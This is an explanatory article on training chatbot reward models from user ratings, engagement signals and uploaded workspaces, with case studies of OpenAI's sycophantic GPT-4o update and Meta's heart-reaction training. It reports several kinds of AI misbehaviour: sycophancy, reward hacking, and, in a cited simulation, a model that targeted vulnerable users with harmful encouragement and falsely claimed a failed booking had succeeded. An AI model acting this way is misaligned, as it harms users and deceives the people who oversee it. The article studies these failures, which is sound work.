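# Training reward models on customer feedback and usage data, from rating buttons to uploaded workspaces

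## How user feedback becomes a training signal

Companies that offer AI models as a service can improve the models with data from their users. This data ranges from a click on a thumbs-up button to a copy of the folder a programmer is working in. Most of the models are large language models, which predict text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and in coding assistants such as Cursor. A language model first learns to continue documents by training on an enormous amount of text. Later training shapes which of the many possible continuations it gives, and user feedback is used mainly at this stage.

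Feedback is explicit when the user deliberately gives a judgement, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. It is implicit when the developer treats ordinary behaviour as a judgement, such as when someone copies an answer or complains in the next message. Training adjusts a model's internal weights to raise or lower a number, so the developer must first turn either kind of feedback into a number.

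### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to turn user feedback into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards.

The procedure has three steps. First, the developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and asks people which they prefer. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Second, the developer uses those choices to train a separate model, called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score predicting how good people would judge the answer to be. The reward model is usually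 a language model with a new final layer. Third, the model being trained, called the policy, produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is used in this step because people could never score so many answers.

The last step needs a brake. In the usual objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, the policy maximises

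average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Early in training the two rise together, but under strong optimisation the policy reaches kinds of text that the reward model hardly saw, where surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

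### Paid annotators and customers

In the original method, the judges are paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks and the buyer discards much of the early data.

Customers give feedback without a vendor's contract, on their own tasks and on the model currently in service. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, argues that annotators' judgements may not reflect the priorities of everyday users. But a customer usually sees one answer and responds with one click, if at all. In Meta's data, about one message in a thousand received the heart-shaped reaction the study examined, and some of the feedback was adversarial.

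Customers also rate answers to their own prompts. Researchers have not settled whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the answer, because that person may reward flattery or agreement. A vendor can assign the two jobs to different people, but with a thumbs button the customer does both.

Ratings also suffer from selection bias, because the people who rate differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot gives 800 good answers and 200 bad ones, and that 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones click a button. The company receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so a plain average puts quality at 29% instead of the true 80%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a live system with a raw figure of 34% and a corrected one of 83%. Both numbers come from an earlier filing by Morandi and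 Viswanathan, and any such correction depends on assumptions about who responds.

Some companies with plenty of user data still rely on annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta kept annotators' preferences as the main reward because the signals from users stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Some products get feedback closer to annotators' by asking customers to compare answers. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown a user two answers to choose between. A company may use these choices only to compare models, not to train them.

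### Fitting a reward model to pairs and to single ratings

Where someone has chosen between two answers, developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring the strength of items from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

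As Lambert stresses, only the difference matters: adding five to both scores leaves the probability unchanged.

If a = 2 and b = 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, compared with 0.31 if the judge picks A. The update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, and the changes are larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability. If the judge picks B and we treat the scores as free numbers, a step of size 1 lowers a from 2 to 1.27 and raises b from 1 to 1.73, so the model now gives B a 61% chance. In a real reward model, the update changes the network's weights instead, so the scores of similar answers also change, and the model can score answers that nobody has judged.

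The formula yields a probability because even trained judges are inconsistent. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. A reward model trained on their unanimous verdicts picked the preferred answer 71% of the time on pairs where all three agreed, but only 59% when tested against one randomly chosen annotator's verdict.

A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. The developer can train a classifier to predict the probability p that an answer will get a thumbs-up, and use p as the reward. The loss is −ln p if the user gives a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − p) if not. Suppose the model predicts 20% for a certain kind of answer, and users approve three of the next ten. The loss is 1.61 for each of the three and 0.22 for each of the other seven, an average of 0.64. Predicting 30% would have given an average of 0.61, the lowest possible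 with a single prediction, so training moves p towards the observed frequency.

The classifier learns how often users click, which is an imprecise measure of quality. A single rating also reflects factors such as the topic and the user's mood, which a comparison would cancel out because both answers share them. An answer may therefore score well merely because it appears in a cheerful conversation, where people tend to click. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that clicks, copies and skips also supply no definite negative examples, because a user who did not react may have disliked the answer or may just have moved on.

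### When the user's action is the reward

Some products can do without a reward model because users respond to every output immediately. When a code editor suggests the next few lines, for example, the editor's developer can use the programmer's decision to accept them or not as the reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains its suggestion model this way. RLinf's open reproduction, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), collects the feedback with a simple setup. A modified code editor plug-in reports "accepted" when the programmer presses the Tab key, and "not accepted" when ten seconds pass without that key or the programmer makes another edit. The plug-in sends this report directly to the program that updates the policy.

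The update follows a policy gradient. Suppose the model offers two completions, X and Y, equally often, and users accept X 60% of the time and Y 20%. Acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection 0, so the average reward is 0.40. Because X earns more than this average and Y earns less, one step of size 1 along the gradient shifts the split from 50:50 to 55:45 in favour of X and raises the average reward to 0.42. Repeated steps further increase both X's share and the average reward.

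This arithmetic is valid only if the suggestions came from the policy that the developer is now updating, in which case the data is called on-policy. After each update, the old acceptances reflect the previous version of the model, so the developer has to put the new version in front of users and collect data again. Developers who train reward models use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from a recent relative of the model, but they also benefit from fresh data. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model separately on prompts from the latest version's traffic and on prompts from older versions. The fresh prompts raised their measure of how deeply users engaged by 10.6% relative to the old ones.

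RLinf's published results provide little evidence of how people would judge the completions, because the team lacked enough live users and had another AI model grade them from 0 to 10. On that scale, training raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9.

### From a rating to a whole environment

A rating on its own reveals the least about a user, but it is also the least useful for training. A reward model needs the prompt and the answer as inputs, so a company that receives only the rating can count satisfied customers but cannot train a reward model on it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, surveys users about how their session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the survey records the rating but nothing from the session.

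To learn what people liked, the developer needs the conversation as well as the rating. Each example in Han and colleagues' training data included up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt, the answer and the yes-or-no label. The earlier turns may include a medical worry or a colleague's name, and someone who rates one answer may not expect the developer to use the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on the entire conversation after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training.

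The great majority of users never rate anything, but their behaviour in the product also provides feedback. Meta's signals included whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages, which can reveal that an answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. Users' corrections contain even more information, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses them in several kinds of training. The developer can train on the corrected text itself or pair it with the original as the preferred version. Behavioural data is plentiful but hard to interpret, since a long conversation can indicate satisfaction or repeated failure. It also exposes the working habits of people who never chose to give feedback.

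Agents greatly increase the amount of material available. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, reading files and running commands, and the transcript is the full record of the session. If a fifty-step session ends badly, the transcript may show which step went wrong, which a thumbs-down cannot do. But the transcript also contains whatever the agent opened, including source code, customer records and passwords that the user never typed and that may belong to an employer. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript after the survey, Anthropic removes known patterns of access keys before the upload but leaves source code and file contents unchanged.

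The environment is the most extensive kind of usage data. It consists of the code, files, dependencies, settings and tests the agent worked with, and a developer who has a copy can run the task again. A new version of the model can then attempt it hundreds of times with no user present, using the project's own tests to supply the reward. An environment can therefore keep producing on-policy data as the model changes, whereas a transcript becomes outdated. Developers already build simulated environments for this purpose. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes them as the main way to train models like Cursor's agent, and adds that the user is harder to simulate than the computer. A real environment removes the need to simulate the computer, but it contains no opinion from the user, and it yields no reward without a task and a way to check the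 result. It may also expose an entire repository, meaning a project's folder of code with its recorded history of changes, including files the agent never opened and secrets that someone deleted years ago.

### Sending, storing, training and disclosing

The scope of the data does not determine what a company does with it. Sending means that data leaves the user's machine, which happens whenever someone queries a model on a company's servers. Storing means that the company keeps the data afterwards. Under zero data retention, which some business customers can obtain, the provider receives inputs and outputs but does not keep them after processing. Training means that the data changes a model's weights. Disclosure is what the company tells the user about sending, storing and training.

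A single product can have different rules for sending, storing and training on user data. When a Claude Code user shares a transcript after the survey, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months and rules out training on it. When a user types the /feedback command, Anthropic also receives the full conversation, including code, but keeps it for five years and may use the feedback to improve its products. Claude Code also saves transcripts on the user's own disk, for 30 days by default, but saving them there does not send them to Anthropic.

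Terms that permit training do not prove that a company has trained on user data, and a promise not to train leaves open what the company collects and how long it keeps it. A technically skilled user can often check what a program sends by inspecting its network traffic, but storage and training happen on the company's own machines, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's word about them.

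## ChatGPT's rating buttons and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed what they said even when they were wrong. Part of the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI explained the failure twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2.

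### From release to rollback

OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them. The training includes reinforcement learning with several rewards. According to OpenAI, these cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour) and whether users like it. The rewards' relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

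OpenAI's offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of prompts before the release, generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, choices between paired answers and usage. These users seemed to like the model. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

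The A/B test was badly suited to detecting the model's flattery. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test's measures included how many thumbs-up the model received. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a more specific warning, based on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The candidate model, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, testers did not explicitly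 flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had a qualitative warning but based its decision on the metrics.

Complaints came quickly once everyone had the model. OpenAI said it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) says Reddit users reported that the model congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. These anecdotes don't show how often the model responded this way.

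OpenAI had completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. That version dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in use for only a few days, so its extra reward can hardly explain all of these cases.

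OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It explained the new reward a week after the rollout.

### How an added reward can weaken the old one

In April, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory from earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

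An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user presents a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.5 for the flattering one. A model that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Suppose the developer also adds a reward based on whether users return the next day, and it happens to give the same scores as the thumbs-up model. The total reward is a weighted average, so any weight on the new rewards reduces the weight on the primary reward.

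| Weights: primary / thumbs / return | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.9 / 0 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 10% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 35% |
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 55% |

The last column assumes that the starting model gives the two answers equally often and that β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1. Under the ideal policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

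If either new reward is added alone, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, so a developer who tests the changes one at a time and checks only the ranking will see no problem. Adding both puts the flattering answer ahead. The primary reward is unchanged and still favours the candid answer by 0.3, but it now makes up 60% of the total instead of all of it. The thumbs reward alone also raises flattery from 5% of answers to 35%, even though the candid answer still ranks first.

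OpenAI's actual case is less clear. The company has not said how it weighted its rewards, and the update's memory and fresher data need not act as rewards. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. It is also unclear how new training on thumbs ratings was. In April OpenAI described thumbs signals as a normal part of teaching its models, but in May it called the thumbs reward an addition. Willison (2025), commenting on the May account on his blog, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using these clicks this way for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years.

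Users gave these ratings willingly. A thumbs click is about the most deliberate feedback a chatbot can collect, although it also shares the surrounding conversation, and these clicks still helped train a harmful reward. Consent determines whether a company may use the data, but it doesn't ensure that the answers people approve of are good for them, or protect the many users who never rate anything and received the same model.

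### Training on simulated users who reward harm

Months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on ratings could lead to worse behavior than flattery. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they collected conversations with the current version, marked the especially good and bad ones with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and updated the model using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single ratings instead of pairs. They repeated the rounds until the reward stopped rising.

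At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted support for drug use, violence or theft, and agreed with political opinions however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate it lower for mentioning the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

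Because real users differ, the researchers reduced the share of "gameable" users in the therapy-like conversations, meaning those who reward harmful encouragement, and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation and behaved badly only with them. The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) reports that the model told Pedro, a fictional recovering addict, to take methamphetamine to get through the week, but only when its memory described him as dependent on its guidance.

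Such a small group can matter because a policy can give different answers in different contexts, so it can get more reward from the 2% without losing any from the other 98%. Averages then hide the harm. If the thumbs-up rate among the 2% rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, the overall rate rises by 0.8 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement in an A/B test. Paid annotators are less exposed to such targeting because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

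Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour barely declined. The model looked safer on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could mislead a developer. Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour anyway, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, remove conversations with harmful replies before each update. They tried varying its instructions, scoring harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the model could learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter missed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the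 model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

The training involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. They also wrote the gameable users' profiles to suggest gullibility, although the effect persisted without that cue. The results held for other models of up to 27 billion parameters. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward such answers, and the GPT-4o episode is not evidence of targeting. Its flattery was obvious to the public, which helps explain why OpenAI withdrew the update so soon. Carroll told The Washington Post that if a chatbot harmed only a small fraction of users, only the company could detect the harm.

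Users could also exploit the feedback loop deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 paper, describes users who rate answers strategically to plant information in a model that everyone uses.

### What people reward and what training adds

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, who rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Thumbs ratings collected at the end of such chats would therefore tend to favour the answers that had distorted people's judgement. The participants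 were all English speakers in the United States, and the researchers did not train a model on their ratings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a preference into more sycophancy. The starting model's possible answers to a user with a false belief either agree with the user or correct them. Training increases agreement if the average of e^(reward/β) is higher for the agreeing answers. When the optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough. The shift is largest when the starting model is about equally likely to agree or correct, because a model that almost always corrects the user has little agreement to amplify.

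To see how common such rewards are, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model produce several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and reduced it on the others.

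Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the business plan example, a penalty of 0.02 would lower flattery from 55% to 50%, the starting model's rate, whereas the primary reward alone lowers it to 5%. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers also conjecture, but have not tested, that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs button.

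Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After training on example answers, but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small, and larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the examples may have passed on some of its effects.

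*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between studies to a common test, which counts how often a model changes its answer under pressure. That count depends on both how much the user's claim sways the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and later training mostly changes the firmness.

Removing ratings would therefore not eliminate a chatbot's flattery. But these findings do not contradict OpenAI's explanation, which concerns why a model already in use became more flattering after ratings gained influence.

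### Ratings after the rollback

OpenAI maintained that the thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it decided to withdraw the update. Ratings are safer for detecting problems than for training, because someone can read the conversations users disliked and find out what went wrong, whereas training for thumbs-up reinforces any behavior that gets one.

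OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its April account, it had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This will help only if the company measures satisfaction by something other than return visits, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were 13% more likely to want to return to the sycophantic model.

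For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a reward to discourage sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. Some improvement was to be expected, since this measure is so close to the training target. Early tests on live traffic are better evidence, though they still rely on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy. In those tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI still used user feedback to train the router, which chooses the GPT-5 model that handles each request. The router continued to learn from users' preferences, their switches between models, and measured correctness.

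OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, some of its remaining users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day.

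## Meta's training on Love reactions and continued chats

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has described in detail how it trained two of its systems on user feedback. Han and colleagues trained Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, to earn more of the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can leave on an answer. Nie and colleagues trained Meta's AI characters so that users would chat with them more often and for longer. Both teams tested their models on live users, and both describe what went wrong when they optimized too strongly for a reward.

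### Predicting which answers get a heart

The Meta AI team wanted a signal of long-term satisfaction. As a stand-in, it used retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they sent. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%, so the team chose hearts. The difference is small. If half of users would stay anyway, 8% higher odds means about 52% stay. It is also only a correlation, since people who already enjoy the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

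Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. A small Llama 3 model trained on this set outputs P[Love], the probability that an answer will receive a heart. The extra hearts inflate P[Love], which averaged 2.2% for the baseline chatbot's answers, roughly 20 times the real rate. The inflation matters little for training, which depends only on which of several answers scores highest.

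Each example contains one answer and one label, so the team tested whether a model could learn to rank answers from such data. It took a public dataset of paired comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. Real Love reactions are harder to learn from than these labels, because somebody had judged every answer in the public dataset.

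On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] ranked an answer that received a heart above one that did not 85% of the time. To forecast live results, the team also averaged P[Love] over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten earlier chatbot versions. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less.

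None of those ten versions had been trained to raise P[Love], so the correlation may not hold for a model that has. A later Meta study, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), found a similar forecast much less dependable. Its classifier predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours. In one group of 35 tests comparing models from different capability tiers, the classifier alone got the direction of the live result wrong 31 times. Combining it with other information, including the tiers, removed all of these errors.

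P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering unsafe examples out of the data barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

### Hearts against helpfulness and safety

The chatbot was a larger Llama 3 model. Three reward models guided its training, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness and safety models were trained on annotators' comparisons, and P[Love] scored answers to prompts from real users. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one the matching reward model scored highest, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training ran for about 10,000 steps.

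The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love], then randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: helpfulness / safety / Love | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
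| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain raised the number of messages that received a heart from 100 to about 128 in every 100,000. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

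Han and colleagues describe the aggressive version's lower helpfulness as a 16% loss. A percentage means little here because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. A difference of 0.25 implies that a judge would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The paper's summary that training maintained helpfulness and safety is generous, since both got somewhat worse.

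The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only in this version, but in one of their examples, the moderate version greets a user and says goodbye in the same message. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

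Meta had chosen hearts because they correlated with users returning, yet training on them produced a chatbot that rushed to end conversations. A good conversation may lead to both a heart and a return visit, but a farewell can get a heart even when the conversation wasn't good. Han and colleagues limited the problem by keeping the weight on P[Love] low. They also suggest, but did not test, rewarding a high P[Love] only when the answer scores well on helpfulness.

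### Continued chats and thumbs-up as filters

For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues tried five signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, left a heart, left a thumbs-up, left a thumbs-down, or wrote feedback. They trained a classifier for each and kept only two, p(continue) and p(thumb up), which they found consistent and reliable. Their evidence is a small study in which these two largely agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences. They therefore judged reliability partly by agreement with the annotators, and that agreement also limits how much the signals can add. The paper gives no comparable results for the other three.

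Even these two signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a character's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the thumbs model favoured wordy answers over questions. They also gave many thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good-nights, which taught the model to favour flattery, much as in the GPT-4o episode. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict reactions well just by recognising the kind of conversation. The models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest answer.

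The team therefore used the signals to help select training examples through rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several answers to each prompt from recent traffic, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. The developer then trains the next version of the model to imitate the kept answers. The team used the user signals as extra scores in this ranking, alongside the annotators' preferences. Ranking answers to the same prompt also reduces the bias from topic and mood.

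Selection is safer mainly because it stops after one round. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a needless goodbye, and the scores always favour those answers. If the developer keeps the best of four and the next model imitates the selected answers perfectly, the share of answers with a goodbye rises to 8%. A second round raises it to 28% and a third to 73%. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four, but repeated the process over thousands of small updates. Nie and colleagues made a new selection for each version, and after the public launch the versions came roughly three to six weeks apart. This gave people time to notice an unwanted pattern before the next round amplified it.

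The characters' training still included reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the reward. The reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. In the live test, chatting per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues cite this failure as a reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning. But the win rates came from a model of annotators' preferences, and they do not explain what part, if any, user signals played in version 12.

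Afterwards the team set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate. It reports that later versions stayed below this, but in its results version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had one of the largest gains in engagement. A wide gap between the two win rates may be a better warning than a high value for either one.

### What the engagement gains measure

Nie and colleagues measured engagement in week-long A/B tests. Breadth is the average share of days on which a person used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at all. Depth can rise without anyone chatting more, so the two measures need to be read together. For example, if half the users send 10 messages and half send 100, the average is 55, but if the lighter users leave, it rises to 100.

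Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised breadth and seven raised depth, though not the same seven. Five of the gains on each measure were statistically significant. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, from version 14, and 19.4% in depth, from version 13.

None of the published tests isolates the effect of user signals, so their share of these gains is unknown. Some of the gains clearly came from image features instead. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of version 9's gain. Characters that sent images unprompted were the main reason for version 10's gain of 2.1%.

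### Does engagement measure benefit?

Han and colleagues prefer users' own reactions to annotators' judgements, but they claim only that Love reactions are a practical substitute for a measure of true satisfaction. Nie and colleagues have the further difficulty that a conversation with a fictional character has no correct answer to check. They also found that engagement and quality could improve together. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. People who freely return to something they use for entertainment also presumably get something out of it.

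Li and colleagues at Meta make the clearest objection in their conclusion, where they write that "engagement is not user welfare". A user may come back within six hours because the assistant helped or because it did not, and the label is the same in both cases. Training a model towards that label could reward needlessly long conversations. Li and colleagues therefore use their classifier only to decide which models to test first, and leave launch decisions to live experiments and human review. But the live experiments in their study also measure engagement, so they cannot show whether users are better off. Neither of Meta's two training papers reports any measure of users' wellbeing.

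In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a Llama model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included expressing emotion and showing personal interest in the user. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. But the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After the month, Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional or social health.

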